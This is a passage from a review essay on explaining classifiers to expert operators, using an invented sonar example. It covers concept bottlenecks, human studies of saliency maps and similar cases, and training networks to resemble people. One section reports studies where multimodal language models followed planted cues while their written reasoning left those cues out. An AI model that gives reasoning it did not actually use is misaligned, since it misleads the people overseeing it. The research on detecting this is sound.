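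Leakage also affects what happens when an operator corrects a score. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises the errors the classifier still makes in training when every named feature is set to its true value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that operators will usually correct only a few features, and that this can make the label worse. This can happen even without leakage, if two errors cancel each other and the operator corrects only one. The table gives an example, using the weights of the earlier sonar bottleneck for a contact that is really a trawler.

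| | Irregular beat | Steady low tone | Gear noise | Probability of fishing vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Beat corrected | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Beat and tone corrected | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The classifier overstated both the beat and the tone, and the two errors roughly cancelled. If an operator had time to check only the beat, correcting it accurately would make the right label wrong. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage and still be made much worse by corrections. They propose also penalising any single correction that increases the expected error. They report that the combined training makes harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller without losing accuracy.

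A designer may not notice leakage, because it tends to make a classifier look better. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. If analysts' ratings of six constructs can identify the class at most 80 per cent of the time, and a bottleneck with the same six constructs reaches 90 per cent, the extra ten points come from information other than those ratings. But a low leakage score doesn't always mean the classifier is using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image.

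A construct score may also be correct for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports saliency maps for a bottleneck that scored the colour of a bird's legs, and none highlighted the legs. This is not conclusive, because saliency maps may misrepresent what a model uses. A sonar bottleneck could similarly learn to score "irregular beat" from the pump, since the two always occur together in the invented recordings. The label would then depend on the beat score, as the display claims, but the beat score would depend on the pump.

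### Reasons written by a language model

Some newer classifiers are multimodal language models, which take images or sound as well as text and can write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning reads much like an expert's account. To test whether it gives the model's real reasons, researchers add a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

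Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models that read images. In one task, the models decided which of two outlined objects was closer to the camera. The cues included a written hint, a thicker outline around one object and the objects' left-right position. In their reasoning, the models mentioned written hints more often than visual cues, and rarely mentioned outlines or position. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned cues much more often than the other models, which almost never did.

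The researchers also used photographs that already contained a shortcut. When the models classified birds as water birds or land birds, they often cited the scenery as a reason. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, gender affected their accuracy, but none of them cited it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models give the reasons that seem reasonable to state. If so, a sonar model is more likely to write "irregular beat" than "hum from the hydrophone", whichever it used. An instruction to answer only in analysts' constructs would make it even less likely to mention the hum, which isn't one of those constructs.

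A model can also mention a cue and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models the colour of a shape after adding marks to the image pointing to a wrong answer. They then added text pointing to the same wrong answer. The table shows one model's results on 50 images that it had classified correctly without any cue.

| | Misleading marks | Misleading marks and text |
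|---|---|---|
| Gave the endorsed wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Did so without mentioning any cue | 40 | 6 |

By the usual measure, the explanations became much better, while the answers got slightly worse. But the explanations were still incomplete. Of the 49 wrong answers given with both cues present, 35 came with reasoning that mentioned only the text, and just eight came with reasoning that mentioned the marks. A reader would probably have expected removing the text to fix the problem, but the marks alone had caused 44 wrong answers.

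Asking for evidence didn't solve this. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to describe the visual evidence and any cues before answering, its silent errors on 40 matched images fell from six to none, but it still gave the endorsed wrong answer on 39. Across 12 comparisons of models and tasks, the instruction increased such errors in seven and reduced them in three. A newer model followed the marks on only eight of 48 images, but on 24 when the text was added.

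Most of these tests used few pictures and had another language model judge the written reasoning, and the open models in the 2026 study were small. None of the tests involved sonar. Stronger models may do better, but a designer would have to show this by testing them with cues planted in sonar recordings, because well-written reasons are not evidence that they do. People also give reasons that did not affect their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did with the stockings. But *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reports that people followed the rules they had stated for their own judgements, while the tested models did not.

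### Usefulness without faithfulness

Research on human-computer interaction usually judges an explanation by how well people perform with it. On this view, an explanation that helps an operator make a decision does not have to describe how the classifier works. Similarly, when one colleague tells another that a beat sounded rough, the remark is useful even though it does not describe how the speaker's hearing works.

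The offshore fishing vessel in the earlier table supports this view. The background classifier labels it a merchant ship, but a display that shows every measured construct would put "irregular beat" beside that label. The operator would have good reason to doubt the label, because the beat was measured by a separate program in which the pump had not caused an error. A faithful account of the classifier's internal values might not have helped.

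Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would show what mattered to the model. They conclude that users' performance cannot measure faithfulness.

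It also shows the weakness of relying on usefulness alone. To change its highlights in this way, the system would need an estimate of when it was likely to be wrong, which it could give the operator more simply as a confidence figure. The link between sensible reasons and right answers could also fail in unfamiliar water, and good results in earlier trials would not reveal this risk.

For an operator, much of the disagreement is about the word "because". The wording "Merchant ship. Measured separately: irregular beat, no gear noise" gives the operator the same facts about the sound without claiming that the classifier used them. The operator can then treat the measurements as a second opinion. But an engineer repairing the classifier, or someone investigating why it failed, needs to know what caused the label, so separate measurements are not enough.

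### Joining the classifier to explicit knowledge

In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues take the much stricter view that machine-learned systems cannot truly explain themselves. They argue that research on explainable AI avoids this problem by redefining "explanation" to include rationales produced after the fact. They accept that some systems can be useful without explanations. For example, doctors can use a program that reads X-rays if they know its strengths and weaknesses well enough to treat it as an aid. But for critical systems that act autonomously, they want reasoning that uses explicit knowledge, with machine learning only for the parts that nobody needs explained.

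They demonstrate this with two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, that search an apartment for lost keys. The robots' knowledge consists of defined concepts, their properties, and plans with conditions. Before searching, the ground vehicle checks whether it has information on what the object is, what it looks like and where the owner last saw it, and asks for whatever is missing. Panels on the screen show how it interpreted the request, what is on its agenda and its reasoning, translated into English. The panels leave out how the robots move, which the designers treat as unexplainable.

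A sonar system built this way could use a network to detect an irregular beat or gear noise, then apply written rules to choose the class. The display would show the rules the program actually followed, and much less information could leak if the network passed on only "present" or "absent". But recognising the sound is most of the work in classifying a vessel, and the rules could not explain why the network had detected an irregular beat. The pump might have caused that detection.

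The proposal also requires someone to write down the knowledge, including the exceptions, and experts may not be able to state all of it. Nirenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to decide what to tell a particular person and how. They present the robots as a demonstration and report no experiment on whether people who saw the panels caught more of the robots' mistakes.

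## Experiments on explanations that resemble human reasoning

Explanations that resemble an operator's own reasoning may improve the operator's decisions, or may only make the operator like the display more. Researchers have studied this by varying how sensible an explanation looks to people and by measuring how closely it matches the explanations people give. Most of their experiments used everyday photographs and participants without special training. Two others tested air traffic controllers and operators who classify sonar images for mine hunting.

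### Four outcomes

Researchers may say that an explanation helped when they have measured only one of four outcomes. An explanation can improve one outcome without improving the others.

| Outcome | Typical measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of satisfaction, trust or willingness to use the system | Whether the system deserves them |
| Predicting the classifier | How often people guess its label before they see it | Whether they know the right label |
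| Accuracy | How often the final label is right | Whether the explanation made the difference |
| Catching errors | How many wrong labels people reject | How many right labels they also reject |

An explanation can help an analyst predict a classifier's labels without making the analyst like the classifier or helping to catch its errors. An analyst who knew that the classifier was responding to a harbour pump could predict every label, but would probably dislike the classifier and have reason to doubt all its labels, right and wrong. To catch the errors, the analyst would still have to listen to each contact and judge whether it was a fishing vessel.

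The best-supported effect of resemblance to human reasoning is on how much people like a classifier, since they think less of one whose reasons seem senseless to them. Saliency maps and examples of similar cases have each helped people predict a classifier's decisions, but the maps helped mainly when the classifier was wrong and its reasons were unexpected. Pointing out matching parts of two pictures has helped people reject wrong labels, though perhaps not because it resembles human reasoning. Neither study of trained operators showed that explanations made their decisions more accurate.

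### How people explain what they see

"Human reasoning" could mean how people classify something or how they explain the classification afterwards. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, found that people look at a picture differently when classifying it than when explaining the classification. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 62 people recruited at a university during both tasks. Participants first named the objects in 160 photographs from 20 categories, such as lion, harp and umbrella. They then saw the same photographs with the correct labels and wrote explanations for someone who did not know the categories, such as a very young child.

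The researchers found that some people focused on a small part of the pictured object, while others explored a wider area. People explored more when they explained a label than when they chose one, probably because choosing a label requires only enough evidence to decide, whereas an explanation might cover everything relevant. How much a person explored in one task did not predict how much they explored in the other.

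Two computer-vision specialists then rated how well each explanation would teach the category to a newcomer. Another 124 people read the explanations without the pictures and guessed the categories.

| | People who explored | People who focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for teaching (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Categories guessed correctly | 53% | 63% |

People who explored tended to describe what they could see, such as black and white stripes. People who focused used more words close in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for a sofa. Those words make the label easier to guess than visual descriptions do, but an operator already has the label and needs something to check, so the visual descriptions are probably more useful.

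Qi and colleagues also compared people's gaze with saliency maps for a standard image classifier. The maps resembled people's gaze more when people were explaining than when they were classifying, especially the gaze of people who explored. Methods that cover parts of a picture and measure how the classifier's score changes produced the closest maps. A method that uses the network's internal gradients produced maps that matched less closely.

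This comparison measures plausibility, so it cannot show which maps were more faithful. A hand-drawn outline of the object matched people's gaze better than the gradient method did, and about as well as one of the covering methods, although the outline contained no information about the classifier. Nobody used a map to make a decision, so the study provides no evidence on any of the four outcomes.

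The study clarifies that a display like VINAS resembles the way analysts explain sounds, because the display's constructs come from their descriptions of how sounds differ. Analysts may attend to much less when they classify a contact in 30 seconds.

### Reasons that make no sense to people

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested how people's opinion of a classifier changes when its reasons do not look like human ones. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. The system was right 95 per cent of the time (two mistakes) for some students and 70 per cent of the time (twelve mistakes) for others.

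One group saw only the labels, while the other groups also saw red boxes that supposedly marked what the system had used. Meaningful boxes covered features such as eyes, ears and paws, while less meaningful boxes covered the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and checked with 14 other people that the two kinds looked clearly different.

The students then saw 50 new pictures without labels or boxes and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. They also estimated its overall accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the less meaningful boxes expected more mistakes than either other group. Their percentage estimates were also lower, though only the difference from the group that saw no boxes was significant.

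Students who saw meaningful boxes did not perceive the classifier as more accurate than students who saw only labels. But with about 20 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The result measures people's opinion of the system, so it belongs with the results on liking. The students made predictions, but no real classifier had labelled the new pictures, so the researchers could count only how often students expected a right answer. The study does not show whether students could predict which pictures a real classifier would get wrong. It also doesn't usefully measure whether people can catch errors, since anyone can see when a system has labelled a cat as a dog.

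The students' low estimates could be quite reasonable for new pictures, although Nourani and colleagues treat them as a misjudgement because the students had watched the system do better. A classifier that recognises cats by the grass behind them may fail when the cat is on a sofa. Similarly, an analyst who saw that the background sonar classifier was responding to the pump would have been right to expect it to do worse than it had in the past.

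The researchers point out that a reason can look meaningless to people and still be faithful, so strange reasons can be a useful warning. Translating every reason into familiar constructs will probably make the classifier more popular, but it may also remove the operator's best clue that the classifier has learned something odd.

### People expect the classifier to agree with them

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people treat a classifier much as they treat another person. Without other information, people assume it will label things as they would, which the researchers call projecting their own beliefs onto it. When people see an explanation, they compare it with the explanations they would have given for each possible label and favour the label whose explanation is most similar.

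The model combines these steps with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

Here x is the picture, e is the saliency map and c is a label. P(c | x) is how likely the person thought it was, before seeing the map, that the classifier had chosen c. The term p(e | c, x) measures how well the map fits the person's own explanation for c, and it follows a similarity rule:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

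Similarity is 1 when two maps highlight the same places in the same proportions, and 0 when they highlight entirely different places. The researchers calculate it by multiplying the two maps' values at each point, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the maps' lengths. A map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The fit declines exponentially as the maps become less alike, as in Nosofsky's model of how people compare a new object with remembered cases. The constant λ sets how quickly it declines.

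Suppose a sonar analyst hears a contact and thinks it is a trawler. The analyst gives an 80 per cent chance that the classifier has chosen "trawler" and a 20 per cent chance that it has chosen "merchant ship". A saliency map then shows how much each of three frequency bands mattered to the classifier's choice. The numbers are invented, and λ is 3.

| Map | Low band | Middle band | High band | Similarity to the classifier's map |
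|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's map | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| What the analyst would highlight for a merchant ship | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| What the analyst would highlight for a trawler | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The map fits "merchant ship" better by a factor of exp(3 × (0.89 − 0.20)), or about 8. This raises the analyst's odds that the classifier chose "merchant ship" from 1:4 to about 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent, although the analyst still hears a trawler.

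To test the model, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs that an image classifier had already labelled, 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants saw two labels, one of them correct, and chose the one they thought the classifier had given. Of the 87 people in the final analysis, 41 saw only the photographs and 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants marked the regions that mattered for each label, providing the "own explanations" that the model needs.

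People without maps expected the correct label 73 per cent of the time, as they would if they projected their own judgement onto the classifier. Maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right, although the 3-point difference could easily be chance. The effect varied a great deal between maps, and 33 of the 89 made predictions worse.

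The model's predictions for each photograph correlated closely with what people chose (0.86). Some of this agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group that had judged the same photographs without maps. But the full model also did better than one that used starting beliefs alone and versions with a less natural similarity rule. The drawings may be its weakest part. For the correct label, people were told only to enclose the object, and an outline doesn't quite show why a person would choose that label. For the other label, they marked what they believed "the robot" had attended to.

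Maps improved predictions by 8 points on average because the classifier made unusually many mistakes, getting two photographs in three wrong. If it had been right nine times in ten and the two effects had stayed the same, maps would have made predictions about 1 point worse. At that accuracy, the average gain would have been only 1.4 points even if the 3-point loss was due to chance.

This experiment measured only how well people predicted the classifier. An operator sees the label immediately and needs to know whether it is right, whereas these participants could usually see the right answer for themselves. The model still implies a problem for expert-based explanation. In the model, if a display reads "merchant ship" and gives exactly the reason an analyst would give for that label, the reason makes the analyst surer that the classifier chose "merchant ship", which the display already shows.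 The analyst learns much more from a reason that fits a different label or none.

### Predicting the classifier from similar cases

People often classify a new object by comparing it with cases they remember, so showing similar cases might be a natural way to explain a classifier's decisions. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* with 149 online participants and a program that classified photographs as related to baseball or not. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, participants did not learn to predict a classifier's decisions with practice, and tended to assume that it saw pictures much as they did.

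Participants in the new study saw three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer and then received feedback. One group saw only the photographs throughout. From the second block on, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. These were the pictures closest to it on a map of the features that the program's neural network had extracted.

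| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours shown from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Neighbours clearly helped, raising the average score from below 14 to just above it by the last block. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so a participant who recognised every photograph and always predicted the correct answer would have scored 14 without learning anything about the classifier.

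Some participants did learn what mattered to the classifier. One of the better performers had expected bats and gloves to matter, then decided that the field and the players' uniforms were more important. People who saw neighbours also wrote more about the classifier and less about the individual photograph. They predicted better than the other group but were slightly less confident, with an average rating of 4.75 out of 7 compared with 4.89, so measuring only confidence would have favoured the worse display.

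The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. Participants who saw them classified 98.9 per cent of photographs correctly in the first block, but only 92.4 and 93.4 per cent in the next two. The other group stayed at about 98 per cent. In a block of 20, the neighbours therefore led participants to misclassify about one more photograph themselves, but also to make up to one and a half more correct predictions. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that seeing how the classifier grouped pictures had changed how people saw them.

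The experiment probably misled people more often than an ordinary set of photographs would have, because the researchers chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. A baseball picture, for example, might appear above several pictures of soccer. But people made these mistakes even with clear pictures of a familiar sport, and an analyst listening to a faint contact may be easier to influence.

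The similar pictures also only partly explained how the program chose its labels. It used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, with 4,096 features. The similar pictures came from a map that reduced those features to two dimensions. The forest did not use these pictures to choose a label, although a person might well label a photograph by its likeness to four others.

### Rejecting wrong labels by matching parts

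Similar cases can be more useful if the display also shows which parts are alike. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two image classifiers that match parts of a new picture with parts of stored ones before choosing a label. The user sees the matches that the classifier used. In a large study with everyday photographs and pictures of birds, people found these explanations more useful than whole similar pictures. People who saw the matches were also better at rejecting the classifier's wrong labels than those who saw any other explanation tested.

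People and the classifier together were more accurate than either alone, a synergy that meta-analyses of human-AI teams did not find on average. The gain suggests that users were not just rejecting more labels indiscriminately.

Of the experiments described here, this one provides the strongest evidence on accuracy and on catching errors. It provides weaker evidence that resembling human reasoning helps, because the explanations differed from whole similar pictures in more than one way. They matched a beak in one picture to a beak in another, as a birdwatcher might. But the matches also directed people to specific details they could check, and they were part of how the classifier reached its label. Either of these two advantages could explain the result, even if people had found the matches unlike their own reasoning.

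Classifiers with this design were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than two standard classifiers on pictures like those they had learned from. But they were 1 to 4 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, which might be useful on a submarine that enters new waters.

### Tests with trained operators

Mine hunters do much the same job as the operator of a sonar classifier, but they work from detailed active-sonar images of the seabed. They decide whether each object in an image could be a mine. Richard and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, compared operators at several levels of assistance, from working alone to having a classifier's label and a saliency map shown as a heat map.

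The heat maps did not improve the operators' classifications and lengthened response times, but half of the operators saw some use in them. A related paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken as the measures that matter in operation, and reports the same overall result.

Heat maps could help an operator catch more of a classifier's errors without improving overall accuracy. When there are only two possible labels, an operator who rejects one has chosen the other. If heat maps led an operator to reject five wrong labels and five right ones out of 100, the five corrections and five new errors would cancel out.

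These experiments give reason for caution about heat maps, but they are weaker evidence about explanations in experts' terms. A hypothetical explanation such as "the shadow is long for an object this size" would be much closer to an operator's own reasoning than a highlighted area, and could have a different effect. It might also be quicker to read.

Air traffic controllers have tested another kind of heat map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 experts, averaging 15 years' experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. In a simulator, a program searched through many routes and proposed changes that would keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed solution, with the instructions to give each aircraft. The other also coloured the routes the program had explored, green where an aircraft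 could fly safely and red where it would come too close to another. A controller could see from the colours why the program had not turned an aircraft the other way.

The researchers asked the controllers for their opinions and recorded their brain activity to estimate workload and acceptance. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the heat map had no effect.

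| Measure | Result with the heat map | p |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use the program | Higher | 0.048 |
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 |

Each controller completed one measured scenario with each display. Testing four measures makes a chance result more likely, so a common correction would require p to be below 0.0125. Neither apparent benefit would meet that threshold, and Cartocci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

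The interviews also complicate the finding on willingness to use the program. Students generally preferred the heat map, but the experts ended up favouring the plain display because they worried the colours would clutter the screen and hide important information. The questionnaire showed no significant difference in how the groups responded to the heat map, but a difference could easily have gone undetected with only 21 people. Both groups' comments suggested that heat maps would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

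The experts also complained that the program did not fully capture their own strategies, such as sharing the penalties of a conflict among several flights. The heat map gave them a clearer view of a search that was unlike their own reasoning. If they preferred the plain display partly because of this mismatch, explaining the search more clearly would not have helped. They might have responded better to a program based on the same factors they considered.

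Controllers rated how far they agreed with the proposed solutions, but the researchers did not measure accuracy or test whether controllers could tell a bad solution from a good one. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work which found that controllers value explanations most when they have to document a decision or when the program's advice conflicts with their own judgement. When the advice matches their judgement, an explanation may only add to their workload.

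None of these experiments changed how human a reason sounded while keeping its information the same. A sonar experiment could do this by giving two groups of analysts the same recordings, labels and confidence figures, but showing one group "gaps between propeller strokes vary by 15 per cent" and the other "irregular beat". Both phrases would come from the same measurement in a classifier known to use it, so neither would be more faithful. If the analysts who read "irregular beat" accepted fewer wrong labels and at least as many right ones, the improvement would be due to the familiar wording.

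## When the classifier and the expert classify differently

An explanation in experts' terms works best when the classifier and the expert respond to much the same things, but often they don't.

### What people expect of a classifier

People often expect a classifier to choose the labels they would. Mueller (2020) argues in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* that they also expect it to think as they do, extending earlier findings that people treat computers socially. His paper is a commentary, but it draws on decades of experiments with people and on his and his colleagues' tests of commercial image classifiers. The first two columns of the table come from his comparison, and the last column applies that comparison to sonar.

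| What people do | What image classifiers typically do | What a sonar operator might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer everyday labels such as "dog" | Choose from their trained classes (one popular network has over 100 types of dog but no "dog") | An exact vessel type means the classifier recognised that type |
| Learn a class from a few examples | Need many examples | One correction will prevent the same mistake |
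| Invent classes when they need them, such as things to take camping | Keep to a fixed set | The classifier can pick out anything that might have nets down |
| Recognise objects that are turned, partly hidden or drawn in outline | Often do worse after such changes | The classifier copes with masking as well as an analyst does |
| Use theories, so that a dolphin is a mammal | Rely on patterns in their training examples | The classifier knows why a trawler moves slowly |

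Mueller suspects that classifiers' categories resemble ours mainly because people chose the training labels. An explanation in experts' terms adds human reasons to those labels, so it may strengthen the assumption that the classifier thinks like a person. An analyst who reads "irregular beat" would expect the classifier to handle a faint beat much as a colleague would.

### Experts who disagree with one another

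Experts do not always agree on a classification. In a 2015 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, 115 American pathologists diagnosed breast biopsies, and their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel 75 per cent of the time. The figure was 96 per cent for invasive cancer but 48 per cent for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

An explanation in experts' terms is still informative if experts notice the same things and disagree only about what those things mean. Two analysts may both hear an irregular beat, which one attributes to a trawler and the other to a merchant ship with a damaged propeller. "Irregular beat" gives both something to check. But if they disagree about whether the beat is irregular, the phrase can mislead, because each analyst will interpret it by their own standard. If analysts' ratings often differ for a certain kind of sound, the display could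 include a warning.

### Operators who are not experts

In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) argue that designers should study users' knowledge, goals and working conditions before deciding what to explain. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) distinguish a trainee, who wants to learn the criteria for a decision, from an analyst, who wants to apply the system's recommendation. A manager whom the analyst briefs would probably need a different explanation from either.

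A trainee sonar analyst could learn from the explanation "irregular beat" if the display also played regular and irregular examples. Without them, the trainee could repeat the explanation but not check it, and might trust the label more without good reason. Junior staff may also find it harder to disagree with the classifier. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency-care experiment in which a trainee surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in real time, because they assumed its designers had trained it on the best standard.

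A commanding officer may not need the acoustic terms. An explanation such as "Could be towing nets; another ship may be hiding the noise" is easier to act on than a list of sounds.

### Features people cannot perceive

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could classify patients as male or female from photographs of their retinas. Its AUC was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference that would let them do the same. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's output highlighted mostly the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula. Doctors have names for all of these structures, but naming them does not explain the classification, because both men and women have them.

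Features that people can't see may still be reliable. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made slight changes to photographs so that a network classified a dog as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They labelled such pictures "cat" and trained a second network on them. Although the training pictures looked mislabelled to people, the second network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

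When none of the analysts' constructs accounts for the classifier's label, the label can't be explained in their terms, and the display should report this. Sonar equipment can partly help by speeding up recordings of some sounds that are too low for people to hear. Played eight times faster, a 10-hertz tone becomes an audible 80-hertz tone. Faster playback won't help with a pattern spread thinly over thousands of measurements.

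### A classifier that is more accurate than the expert

In 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues compared a network for reading mammograms with six radiologists, and the network outperformed all six. It detected one cancer that all of them had missed, but missed another that all of them had found.

When a classifier is more accurate than an expert, the expert's reasons are least reliable in the cases where the classifier can help most. Suppose a classifier labels 90 contacts in 100 correctly and an analyst labels 80 correctly. If there are only two classes and the classifier's errors are unrelated to the analyst's, the two will disagree on 26 contacts, and the classifier will be right on 18 of those. An analyst who rejected every label that conflicted with their own reasoning would correct 8 mistakes and make 18 new ones.

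An explanation in the analyst's terms could make the analyst more likely to reject a correct label. If the classifier correctly labels a contact as a trawler from a feature the analyst can't hear, the display may show only weak or contrary reasons for the label. Explanations would still be useful for the other eight contacts if they showed, for example, that the classifier had ignored a louder ship nearby.

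### Making the classifier more like people

Mueller suggests dealing with the mismatch by changing the machine, the person, or how they interact. If engineers could make the classifier group things as people do, an explanation in human terms would more likely be faithful.

Training a classifier to rely on the same parts of an image as people do can also make it more accurate. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared 84 image networks with data on which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. The more accurate networks were generally less like people, but a new training routine that brought the networks' strategies closer to people's also improved their accuracy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same improvement in four network designs, which became more accurate and more human-like than versions trained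 only to classify.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to judge likeness between pictures as people do. They used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. They adjusted one network until its choices resembled people's, used it to judge a large number of new sets of three, and then trained other networks to reproduce those judgements.

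The largest improvement came when the pictures showed broadly different things. Before this training, one network matched the majority's choice 36 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards, the networks matched it 66 to 69 per cent of the time, above the 62 per cent agreement among people. Performance also improved in 32 of 40 cases where networks had to classify pictures after seeing only one example of each class. On photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

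These results show that training a network to judge similarity more as people do need not reduce its accuracy, at least on everyday photographs. But the correct answers in these tests are themselves human categories. One network initially placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds. The training moved them closer to other animals, which helps on a test that counts lizards as animals. A vessel's class, however, does not depend on how the vessel sounds to people. If a trawler and a merchant ship sound alike to analysts, a network trained on the analysts' similarity judgments might miss a difference it could otherwise have detected.

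People also judge similarity differently depending on the task. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that taking context into account brings machines' similarity judgements closer to people's. Engineers who wanted a sonar network to judge similarity as analysts do would therefore need to collect judgements analysts make while classifying vessels, since general judgements about which sounds are similar might not be enough.

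### Losing a second opinion

A classifier made more like people could also make their mistakes. Mueller warns against reproducing human faults such as forgetting and ignoring how common each class is. The second fault probably contributed to the Karen accident.

A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the analyst is less useful as a check. In the table, an analyst sorts 100 contacts into two possible classes and labels 80 correctly. Whenever the analyst and the classifier disagree, the crew investigates and finds the right answer three times in four. All the numbers are invented.

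| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors | Shared errors, more accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Both right | 64 | 75 | 78 |
| Only one right | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Chance that a label is right when both agree | 94% | 83% | 86% |
| Team's correct labels | 88 | 82.5 | 84.75 |

The classifier in the last column is more accurate than the one in the first, but the team does worse with it, and even slightly worse than that classifier would alone. The crew has a reason to listen again when it disagrees with the classifier, but not when both make the same error. The number of contacts with these shared errors rises from four to 13.

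In real sonar, the classifier's errors and the analyst's are probably at least partly related, since masking makes a contact harder for both to classify. It is unclear how much human-like training increases this overlap. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not report whether their networks made more of the same mistakes as people after training, but two of their findings make it plausible. Different networks became much more alike, so consulting several of them would probably provide less independent evidence than before. The networks' uncertainty also matched people's response times more closely, with the correlation rising from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 for broadly different pictures. If a classifier is unsure about the same contacts as the analyst, its uncertainty accurately indicates that they are difficult, but does little to help the analyst classify them.

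The risk of the classifier picking up analysts' mistakes depends on what the designer copies from them. Using their vocabulary on a display doesn't change the classifier's errors. Training the classifier on analysts' ratings of the beat can pass on their mishearings, and training it on their labels can pass on any mistake they make consistently. Training it on the vessels' true classes, from position records for example, avoids the mistaken labels.

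### Teaching people the machine's concepts

If a classifier's decisions rely on something useful that experts don't know, experts may be able to learn it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human examples and plays better than any person.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal values for directions that corresponded to its plans, without starting from concepts people had already named. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

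Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw 12 or 16 positions at a time, and individual gains ranged from one extra correct answer to five. Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

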